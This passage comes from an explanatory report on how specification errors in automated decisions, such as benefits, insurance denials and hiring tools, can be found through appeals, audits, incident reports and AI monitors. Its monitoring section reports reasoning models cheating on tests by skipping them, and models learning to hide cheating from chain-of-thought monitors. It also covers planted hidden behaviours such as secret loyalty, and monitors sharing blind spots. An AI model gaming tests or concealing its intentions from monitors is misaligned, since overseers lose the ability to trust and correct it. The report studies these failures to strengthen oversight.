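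The rate also depends on the kind of care. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, covers 19 insurers in June 2024. They denied 12 per cent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 per cent of these denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the appealed denials. For long-term care hospitals, insurers reversed only 36 per cent of appealed denials, according to the companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

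The inspectors took the 95 per cent as a sign that some patients had initially been refused care they needed, and it made them worry about denials that nobody appealed. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* says that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that the inspectors' reports disregarded the context of denials, such as missing documents. The appeal figures are consistent with both explanations.

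The rules for appeals also affect the reversal rate. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to review the case more carefully the second time. Other parts of the insurance market have no automatic review. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives 2025 reversal rates of 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage and 43 per cent in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. The Medicare Advantage figure is not comparable with the 80.7 per cent for 2024 because it covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests.

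### What a random sample of denials found

The benefits office needs a review roughly like the one in HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), which covered 15 large insurers. The inspectors examined 247 refused requests for care from a random sample of denials made in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. Experts in Medicare's coverage rules read the files. If a case depended on medical need, a physician also read it, and the request counted as justified only if a panel of three physicians agreed. The inspectors estimated that 13.3 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's rules (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 19.3 per cent).

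In 2019, by KFF's count, patients and doctors appealed 7.5 per cent of denials, and insurers reversed more than eight in ten of those appealed. That reversal rate was about six times the error rate among all denials. Counting only the corrected mistakes would greatly underestimate the error rate, because only about a fifth of the wrong denials, or 2.8 per cent of all denials, were reversed within three months.

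The files also showed why insurers had refused. One insurer denied a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because its own criteria allowed one walking aid every five years, and the patient already had a cane. Medicare's rule for walkers has no such limit. This looks like a specification error in a hand-written rule, because an employee who followed the insurer's criteria perfectly would still have refused the walker. That is hard to confirm, though, because insurers may use their own criteria if these are no more restrictive than Medicare's, and the official guidance was too vague for the inspectors to say whether some of the denials were allowed.

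In another case, a randomly sampled $108 claim led an insurer to a programming fault that may have affected 163 other payments. That was an ordinary software fault, but it shows how checking one file can uncover errors in many others that nobody had complained about.

The findings reached people who could change the rules, but slowly. In April 2022 the inspectors recommended clearer guidance, and the agency that runs Medicare agreed. A new federal rule required insurers to apply the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare from 2024, more than four years after the week in the sample.

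### A disputed "90 per cent error rate"

One lawsuit shows how easily a figure about appeals can become a claim about an algorithm. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), families allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care, although the insurance documents promised that clinical staff and physicians would decide. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota described these allegations in a March 2026 order on which documents the company must hand over, but had not yet ruled on whether they were true.

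HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a critical newsletter's account, explains that the program compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need. It also traces the widely repeated "90% error rate" to the complaint. According to the complaint, about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, but only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about the other 9,980.

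Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm, says that nobody uses the tool to make coverage decisions. It describes the tool as a guide to what help a patient may need, in a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. If the families are right, the company used a forecast of how long similar patients stay to decide how long each patient was entitled to stay. In that case, even a perfectly accurate forecast would have cut off people who recover slowly.

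The watchdog's figures can't settle this dispute because they cover admissions, while the lawsuit is largely about ending coverage for people already in a facility. In the watchdog's 2024 data, naviHealth handled half of the requests for skilled nursing admission, and insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's denials on appeal. The summary of the watchdog's report also doesn't mention AI. A random sample of terminated stays, with the program's forecast attached to each file, would be much better evidence.

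### From one appeal to a new objective

A successful appeal restores one person's payments but can leave the rule unchanged, as Robodebt showed. Appeals can correct an objective only if the office records why each one succeeded and sends the totals for each reason to whoever chose the label the model predicts.

If 29 of the month's 36 successful appeals come from people with uneven pay, the label's owner has a hypothesis to test on a random sample. But the office should be wary of trends in the number of appeals, because a clearer letter or a new advice centre can raise that number without the model getting any worse.

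### The hiring audits New York City requires

An audit can include people who never complain. New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful test of this because it makes audits of hiring tools compulsory. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers who use an automated tool for hiring or promotion must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city can fine those who don't.

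In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that an early search of several hundred employers' websites by student investigators had found published audits at only a small minority. They could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. An employer with no published audit may have no such tool, may have judged its tool exempt, or may be ignoring its duty. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

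The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the Comptroller reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the city had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints.

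Complaints were bound to be a weak trigger for this law, because people cannot complain about screening they do not know happened. According to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, applicants often did not know a tool had screened them, and the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

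### Could the required ratio reveal a wrong objective?

Better enforcement would produce more audits, but each would still report the same measure. For every sex and racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool passes 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio.

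The ratio can reveal a symptom of a specification error. Amazon's CV tool, for example, would probably have had a low ratio for women. But Amazon could have raised the ratio by removing phrases such as "women's chess club captain" from the CVs, and the tool would still have scored CVs by their resemblance to those of past employees.

The ratio does not depend on who would do the job well. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 men and 300 of the 1,000 women would be good employees, and the tool passes 200 people from each group. The ratio is 1 whether each 200 includes 180 good candidates or only 60, the number a lottery would select on average.

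The ratio of selection rates can even make the wrong group look disadvantaged, as it would have for the American health-care algorithm that predicted cost. Black patients were about 12 per cent of the people in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, but 17.7 per cent of those whose scores put them forward automatically. White patients would have looked disadvantaged, with a ratio of roughly 0.65, although Black patients with the same score were sicker.

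An audit for specification errors would therefore have to identify the label and compare the tool's choices with a measure that did not come from that label. For a hiring tool, that measure might be the later job performance of the people hired, including some applicants whom the tool rejected but the employer hired anyway. Without those rejected applicants, the audit would have the selective-labels problem.

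### Auditors with access, and without it

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires a much broader audit. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create, including the risks their ranking systems pose to public debate, children and mental health. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. Independent auditors check each year whether the company has met these and other duties, and the company must give them access to its data and premises.

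An auditor with that access could have read memos like those of Facebook's researchers. If the audit opinion is less than fully positive, the law gives the company a month to set out what it will change or justify leaving things as they are. The reports go to regulators, and the European Commission can fine companies that break the law.

Even so, these auditors judge whether a company has met its legal duties, not whether its ranking pursues the right objective. A company can describe a risk carefully and add a few mitigations while its ranking continues to promote quarrels. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, though the law restricts what other business they can do together.

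Outsiders can still run a paired test without seeing the label or any real claimant's file. Economists have long sent employers matched CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and the same method works on a model. Suppose a charity persuades the benefits office to let it submit invented claims to a test copy of the model. One invented claimant earns £1,500 every month, and the other earns the same £18,000 a year in uneven amounts. The law gives both the same entitlement. If the model pays the first and stops the second, the charity has shown that at least one decision is wrong.

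But the charity must suspect uneven pay before it can design the pair. No pair would reveal the landlord's case, because an honest landlord with no tenants and a dishonest one with three would submit identical claims.

### Why slow harm seldom becomes an incident

Aviation became safer partly because airlines and pilots report accidents and near misses, and several organisations now collect similar reports about AI. The public submits reports to the AI Incident Database, mostly as links to news stories, and its editors group stories about the same event. The OECD runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, require incidents to be reported, but these collections mostly contain incidents that journalists have already covered.

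Journalists need an event and a person it happened to. They had both within days of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The health-care algorithm gave them no such event or person, and a database could list it only after researchers published their study.

The benefits office falls in between. Suppose one wrongful stop in 2,000 becomes a news story. At 200 wrongful stops a month, a story would appear about every ten months. One story might describe a fruit picker who fell behind with his rent. The next might describe a supply teacher in a different town who lost her payments over the summer. An editor would probably file them as two incidents and miss that both people had uneven pay.

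Nobody can work out an error rate from an incident database either, because it doesn't count correct decisions and the number of entries rises with press interest as well as with harm. The databases are more useful to people planning similar systems. An official who plans to match benefit claims against yearly tax records could learn from Robodebt that averaging yearly income can produce incorrect debts for people with irregular incomes.

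A flaw report can be filed even if no one has been harmed. It describes a fault and how to reproduce it, much as security researchers report software vulnerabilities. The charity's two invented claims would make a good flaw report. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for flaws in general-purpose AI models, legal protection for people who test them in good faith, and a way of passing each report to other developers whose models may share the fault.

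This suits specification errors better than incident reporting does, but the person who receives the report has to recognise that it describes one. Software teams often sort reports by whether the program behaves as its designers intended. A model that stops the fruit picker's payments reproduces its label correctly, so a technician could close the report as "working as designed". The office should send such reports to somebody who knows the benefit rules and has the authority to question the design.

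### Staff who report from inside

Insiders can sometimes see the objective itself, while appeals and incident reports show only its effects. The Facebook memos became public through insiders. In the UnitedHealth case, HEALTH CARE un-covered cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days the program projected. Staff who missed it risked discipline. If that account is right, staff were under instructions to make stays match the forecast, which no reversal rate could have shown.

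Outsiders who want such documents may have to sue for them. The families sued in November 2023, and 28 months later the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many of the internal records. The order covers the program's development goals, the incentives for staff who recommend care, and the work of UnitedHealth's AI Review Board. It does not require the company to disclose the program's data, rules or source code, so the families may learn what the company wanted from the program without being able to check what it computes.

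Whistleblower laws offer limited help with specification errors. They generally protect people who report lawbreaking or serious danger, and an engineer who thinks investigators' decisions are a poor label for training a model may be unable to show either. For example, California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of that law. It would not cover a report that a model misreads payslips.

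Often nobody inside the organization has enough information to blow the whistle. The engineers in the benefits office know that the model predicts investigators' cuts, but they never meet a fruit picker. The caseworkers meet many fruit pickers but may believe that the model predicts entitlement. The office could easily tell caseworkers what the model predicts by printing one sentence above every score: "This is the chance that an investigator would have cut this claim." It could also name someone outside the model's team to whom any employee can send objections, and require a written answer within a month.

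## Can another AI system watch for it?

Staff, claimants and auditors each see only part of what a system does, but a program could check all 10,000 decisions the benefits office makes each month. An AI monitor is a program, often a language model, that reads another system's inputs, outputs or reasoning and flags suspected faults. Whether it can find a specification error depends mainly on the standard it applies. For example, a monitor trained on the investigators' old decisions would approve the decision to stop the fruit picker's payments.

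### Checking each action against written rules

The simplest monitors involve no learning. People write rules in a formal language, and a program checks each action against them before it takes effect. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a component of this kind for robots. It simulates the outcome of each possible action and selects the most ethical one according to a written logic. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a "normative supervisor" that does a similar job for systems that learn from rewards.

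The supervisor uses two kinds of norm. Regulative norms oblige, forbid or permit an action, and constitutive norms define what counts as what. Suppose the law lets people earn up to £20,000 a year and still claim. The office could write four norms:

- Declared income of £20,000 or less over the past twelve months counts as being within the limit.
- The office must not stop payments to someone within the limit. In symbols this is F(*stop* | *within limit*), where F means "forbidden".
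- The office may stop payments if there is evidence of hidden income, or P(*stop* | *evidence*), where P means "permitted". This permission overrides the prohibition.
- A tax record that shows more than the declared income counts as evidence of hidden income.

The fruit picker declared £18,000, including £4,000 in August, and his tax record matches. When the model predicts a cut, the supervisor turns his file into a list of facts, adds the norms and passes everything to a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements. The prover concludes that he is within the limit, finds no evidence of hidden income and derives that the office must not stop his payments. The supervisor then removes "stop" from the available actions, which leaves "pay" and "refer to a caseworker". For the warehouse worker who hid a second wage, the tax record triggers the permission to stop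 payments, and the stop goes ahead. If every action breaks some norm, the supervisor keeps the ones that break the least.

In the earlier example, 160 of the month's 200 wrongful stops affected people with uneven pay. These norms would block all 160 if those people were within the yearly limit and their tax records arrived in time. If parliament raised the limit, somebody would only have to change one number. But most of the other 340 wrong decisions, including the landlord's, would remain.

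The norms can also contain the original error. If the official who wrote the fourth norm had shared the investigators' view of payslips, the norm might have read "uneven monthly pay counts as evidence of hidden income". The prover would then derive, without any fault in its logic, that the office may stop the fruit picker's payments.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, notes that people often have to write such norms by hand, and that exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions, can be even harder to write. His thesis proposes an algorithm that extracts them from data. If the office ran it on the investigators' past decisions, it would probably extract their habits along with the norms. He also describes "norm avoidance", in which a system trained on rewards learns to game the norms. For example, a benefits agent forbidden to stop a claim could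 leave it "under review" for months, which would hurt the claimant just as much without breaking any of the four norms.

The evidence that this works comes mostly from small simulated worlds. Neufeld used the prover's verdicts as penalties while training a program to play a version of Pac-Man. Eating ghosts raised the score but broke a norm, and the program learned to avoid eating them. Benefit law has far more norms than the game, and some of its terms, such as "good reason", are hard to define in advance.

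### Language models as monitors

A language model can apply a standard that nobody has expressed in formal logic. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly. The monitor reads the agent's reasoning and actions in situations where a mistake would matter, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, it applies to the company's Astra models in ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the API, which lets other companies' software use the models.

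When the monitor detects a possible problem in a chat, the system pauses or ends it. After a pause, the user can read the findings, compare them with the task and in some cases let the agent continue. If the user is on a phone, or if OpenAI retains none of the customer's data, the system may end the chat without a detailed explanation. For API requests, the system can block the rest of the conversation on some types of connection, but on others it can only alert customers who have set up a way to receive alerts. Customers can learn at most a broad category of concern from the alert, so they need their own records to find out what happened.

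The monitor works alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags it. Stopping the conversation does not undo the action. If the benefits office used an agent, the letter ending someone's payments might already be in the post. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Neither document gives an error rate.

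This monitor compares the agent's behaviour with the user's instructions, so it could catch a specification error that OpenAI made in training the agent. For instance, an agent that had learned to finish tasks by any means might delete complaints it was supposed to answer. But if the office wrongly tells the agent to stop payment whenever one month's income exceeds a twelfth of the yearly limit, an agent that does so is following its instructions, so this monitor would not flag it. To catch that error, the office would need a second monitor that checks each file against the benefit rules to see whether the law allows the stop. The office would also have to compare that monitor's results with the caseworkers' random sample before relying on them.

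### Patterns across many conversations

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time, like a caseworker who sees one case at a time, can miss patterns that appear only across many. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a tool that looks for patterns across many conversations with Claude, the language model made by their employer, Anthropic. A language model first records features of each conversation, such as its topic. Clio then converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, placing similar topics close together, and groups neighbouring conversations into clusters. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster, and Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that analysts can browse without reading the conversations.

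To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. It put 94 per cent of them into the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. They estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49. Anthropic also used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which could not have been detected from any single conversation.

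The benefits office could run a similar tool on the letters and chatbot conversations of people whose payments it had stopped. A cluster titled "seasonal workers asking why one good month ended their claim" would connect complaints that look unrelated when they arrive one at a time. The clusters depend on what the office asks the tool to note. If it asks only for the topic, it may get one large cluster called "questions about stopped payments". To find the seasonal workers, somebody would have to think of asking the tool to note how each person was paid for their work.

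Clio also misses some errors because it discards clusters with few accounts or conversations. This rule is meant to keep summaries from identifying anyone, but it also hides an error that affects only a dozen people. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a cluster too small to keep. Lowering the minimum to find rarer errors would increase the risk to privacy.

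### What a model's reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models in training that received unfinished programs and had to make all the tests pass. Sometimes they cheated, for example by making the testing software skip every test. The reward contained a specification error, because OpenAI wanted working programs but rewarded passed tests.

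OpenAI used GPT-4o as a monitor. It caught many more of these cheats when it could read the monitored model's reasoning as well as its actions, because that model often stated its plan openly, sometimes in phrases such as "Let's hack". During training, the monitored model found two cheats that worked in nearly all of its tasks, and staff fixed the bugs that allowed them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

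Training the model until the monitor stops flagging it can teach it to hide its cheating. When Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised the model for reasoning that triggered the monitor, it cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the model had learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of their most capable models.

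More recent work suggests that reasoning can become uninformative without any such pressure. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained two copies of each of three language models on three tasks, one with a reward that matched the stated task and the other with a wrong reward. Both copies saw the same prompts, so the monitor could not tell from the prompt which copy it was reading.

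The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the task and the reasoning but not the final answer, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated task. One of the paper's two scores is the share of the wrongly trained copy's answers that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of the correctly trained copy's answers that it clears. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags each answer with 50% probability scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, on average. The table shows averages over the three models.

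| Stated task | What the wrong reward favoured | How often the wrongly trained copy did it | Monitor's score | Monitor's score after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Judge two answers fairly (people had rated them equal) | Preferring the answer from Google's Gemini | 98% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests but not all | 62% | 0.17 | 0.82 |

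Overall, the monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the answers in which the wrongly trained copies did what the wrong reward favoured. The models mostly reasoned about the task in the prompt and then did something else. In the first task, they wrote about staying within the limit but produced answers up to three times too long. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Luna did better than a weaker monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, on the word-limit and coding tasks, but it caught no more of the bias towards Gemini, because the reasoning rarely mentioned that bias.

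In these experiments the wrong reward contradicted the prompt, which is unusual in practice. Yan and Hewitt therefore repeated the first task without stating the word limit. The monitor's scores fell for two of the three models but rose for the third, whose reasoning listed so many topics to cover that the monitor could predict a long answer.

These results look much worse than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's monitor could also read the model's actions and final output. A simple word count of the output would have caught every overlong answer in Yan and Hewitt's first task. Skipping a set of tests also takes some planning, which a model is likely to write down, whereas a learned habit of writing too much or preferring Gemini may take none.

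### Describing the reward in words

Yan and Hewitt also propose a remedy called reward description training, which works without anyone knowing what is wrong with the reward. During a first training run, the developer regularly stores the model's answers to 50 fixed prompts and their rewards. After the run, another language model reads the answers to the five prompts whose rewards varied most and writes eight guesses about what the reward favours. The developer gives each guess to an untrained copy of the model and keeps the one that raises the copy's reward most. For the second task, one such guess was that the reward favours Gemini's answer regardless of quality.

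The developer then retrains the model from the start. The model writes half of its practice answers with the description in the prompt, but the training treats them as if the description had been absent. The model learns to mention what the reward favours even when nobody has told it.

After this training, the monitor flagged 85 per cent of the answers that followed the wrong reward, up from 18 per cent, and its average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. Its average on the paper's other score, which also penalises flagging a wrongly trained copy when that copy behaves well, rose from 0.13 to 0.37.

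The remedy makes the fault visible but does not correct it, since the retrained models still followed the wrong reward 79 per cent of the time on average. It also produces false alarms. In the judging task, the description of the correct reward was roughly "score the answers as close to equal as possible, whatever their quality". This was accurate, because people had rated each pair equal, but it sounded suspicious and led the monitor to flag correctly trained models. Other descriptions were misleading, such as one in which the reward for correctly trained coding models favoured familiar-looking code over valid alternatives, when it actually depended only on passing the tests. The method also needs a second training run and access to the rewards, which outsiders seldom have. The wrong rewards in the study were deliberately blunt, whereas a wrong reward in a deployed system may agree with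 the intended objective in most cases.

The benefits office's model writes no reasoning for a monitor to read, but the first half of the method might still help. The office could show a language model a few hundred claims with the model's predictions and ask what predicts a stop. If the answer were "uneven monthly pay, even when the yearly total is within the limit", a caseworker who knows the law would recognise the error. The office should then test that description on claims the language model had not seen, because it could be as misleading as the one about familiar-looking code.

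### Searching a model for a hidden objective

Auditors can also question a model directly. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. Developers have since automated much of this work. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), auditing agents helped test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 before its release. *ANCHOR* also describes a newer tool called Petri, which invents scenarios, simulates the software an agent would use and holds long conversations with the model being tested.

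Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested how well an automated investigator could identify behaviours they had planted in language models. The 14 behaviours included flattery, excessive deference to users and secret loyalty to a country. They combined two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. The investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

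The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool. That tool used a second language model to write openings for many texts, which the model under test then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal calculations helped with some models but did less well overall. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned their planted behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples, as most real systems do.

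The investigator easily found flattery, which shows up in ordinary answers, so a similar audit might have caught the GPT-4o update that flattered users. It found deference in only 17 of 64 attempts using conversation alone, and in 41 when it could also read summaries of Petri's longer conversations. But across all behaviours, the summaries lowered the success rate to 30.9 per cent, partly because Petri's standard scenarios focus on a narrow range of dangers, such as sabotage.

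These success rates are probably higher than an owner could expect in practice. The investigator was told that every model had something to find, and wrong guesses weren't penalised. An owner who audits a sound model this way would receive ten false leads. Someone also has to decide whether the unusual behaviour an audit finds conflicts with the intended objective. Loyalty to one country is obviously wrong in a public chatbot, but an auditor who doesn't know the benefit rules might mistake suspicion of uneven payslips for diligence.

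### When two monitors share a blind spot

An owner might hope to catch what one monitor misses by adding another. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of the benefits office's wrong decisions. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If they always miss the same cases, the second monitor adds nothing and the figure stays at 10 per cent. In general, the share that both miss is

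*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the share that each one misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Share that both miss | Out of 500 wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | about 28 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 41 |
| 1 | 10% | 50 |

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In a smaller test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and their ratings tended to differ from people's ratings in the same direction.

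*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared blind spots, because an event nobody could have foreseen counts as an error for all three models.

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so a fair measure of similarity has to allow for that. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the observed figure is 91 per cent, which is halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that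 each model gives to every answer.

Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to mark other models' answers without a list of correct solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of the answers from a larger Llama model, which was more accurate. In a comparison of 130 models, the mistakes of the more capable ones overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers. The researchers caution that they have not shown that similarity causes the higher marks, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. If mistakes continue to overlap more as models improve, monitors may become more likely to share the faults of the systems they check, even as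 people find those faults harder to spot.

A specification error makes this worse, because the wrong decisions it causes resemble one another. A monitor that misses 10 per cent of wrong decisions overall might miss nearly all of those that involve uneven pay. If every available language model treats uneven pay as suspicious, adding more monitors will not help the fruit picker.

The office can measure how much the two monitors' misses overlap. Suppose it gives both monitors 300 old decisions that caseworkers have found to be wrong, and each monitor misses 30. If their misses are independent, they should have about 3 in common. If they have 25 in common, the correlation is about 0.8, and the second monitor catches only 5 of the 30 errors that the first one missed. The office would probably gain more from a monitor that uses different evidence than from another language model. For example, a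 rule that adds up a year's payslips is unlikely to repeat the mistakes of a language model that reads claimants' letters.

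## How is a wrong objective corrected?

An audit or monitor may show the benefits office that its model stops payments to people entitled to them, but the wrongful stops continue until somebody changes the system. The office has to contain the harm, find out which part of the objective is wrong, write a new objective, test it, release it gradually and repair past decisions. These steps depend on records, many of which the office cannot create afterwards.

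| Step | Records the office needs |
|---|---|
| Contain the harm | Earlier versions of the model, threshold and instructions, ready to restore; the name of the person who may suspend the system |
| Find the fault | The inputs, score, model version and outcome of each decision; an account of who produced the labels and how |
| Write a new objective | The purpose in plain words, the legal rules behind it, the trade-offs chosen and who approved them |
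| Test it | Reference-standard decisions that the new model has not trained on; a pass mark set in advance |
| Release it gradually | Which version decided each claim, and how the office assigned claims to versions |
| Give redress | The claimant's contact details, the money withheld, and every other office that received the decision |

### Containing the harm

Restoring an earlier version is quick, but it helps only if that version had a better objective. OpenAI had such a version to return to when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. Restoring an earlier version would not help the benefits office, because every earlier version of its model was trained on the same label. Handing the work back to the investigators would not help either, since the model learned its errors from them.

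A safer fallback is to keep paying everyone the model flags until a caseworker has decided the claim by applying the law. Of the 800 claims the model flags each month, 600 come from people who are not entitled, so the office would overpay them until their claims are decided. If the office knows that most of the errors involve uneven pay, it can limit the fallback to the 400 flagged claims with uneven pay. That protects 160 of the 200 people wrongly flagged each month and delays 240 correct stops instead of 600.

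Owners may need outside pressure to take even this step. In November 2024 journalists published an investigation of a model that Sweden's social insurance agency used to choose people for fraud investigations. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the data protection authority took up the matter in June 2025, and that the agency suspended the model after the authority intervened. At least seven months passed between the journalists' report and the suspension.

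### Choosing what to change

To find the fault, the office reviews the wrong decisions in its random sample. If an experienced investigator would have made the same wrong decision, that suggests the fault is in the label. If the scores are right but the office acts on them too readily, the fault is in the threshold, the score above which it stops a payment.

A threshold implies a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Suppose wrongly stopping a payment does nine times as much harm as wrongly making one, and a claimant has probability *p* of not being entitled. The expected harm of stopping is 9 × (1 − *p*), and the expected harm of paying is *p*. Stopping is better only if *p* is above 0.9. The rule "stop payment when the score passes 0.7" treats a wrongful stop as only 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful payment, a ratio the office may never have intended.

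Changing the threshold takes minutes, but it cannot correct scores that estimate the wrong thing. Suppose the model gives the fruit picker a score of 0.95, the warehouse worker with a hidden second wage 0.80 and the landlord 0.05. If the office raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, it still stops the fruit picker's payments and pays the landlord, and it now also pays the warehouse worker.

These scores need a new label, such as the mix of health and cost that the manufacturer of the American health-care algorithm tried. The benefits office could train its model on new decisions by caseworkers about who was entitled to benefits. To save caseworkers time, it might use software to recalculate yearly income for old claims with uneven pay, and give them only the files that are still doubtful. It also has to keep some of their decisions out of the training data to test the new model.

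| Where to make the change | When it is the right place | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The model accurately predicts the wrong thing | Mistakes that the people who produce the new label also make |
| Loss function | The model learns too little about cases that matter | A wrong label |
| Decision threshold | The scores are right but the balance between mistakes is wrong | Wrong scores |
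| Written instructions | A rule or prompt asks for the wrong thing | Habits the model acquired in training |

People can change written instructions as quickly as a threshold. If the office's agent has been stopping claims because its plan includes a monthly income test, somebody can delete that line today. A habit from training is harder to remove by editing instructions. When OpenAI told Codex not to mention goblins, the instruction did not change the training that had made the word common.

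### Why putting trade-offs into the loss can backfire

Engineers often design the loss function to penalise some mistakes more than others. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this works. Its main example is a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, where missing a case is assumed to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

They compared two ways of using the ratio of 99 to 1. In "weighted training", mistakes on pneumonia count 99 times as much in the loss. In "ex post weighting", the network trains on an ordinary loss and learns to estimate *q*, the plain probability of pneumonia. The engineers then convert each estimate with a formula, which for two possible diagnoses is

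weighted prediction = 99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*)

A patient with a 1 per cent chance of pneumonia gets a weighted prediction of 50 per cent, so doctors would regard anyone whose actual chance is above 1 per cent as a likely case.

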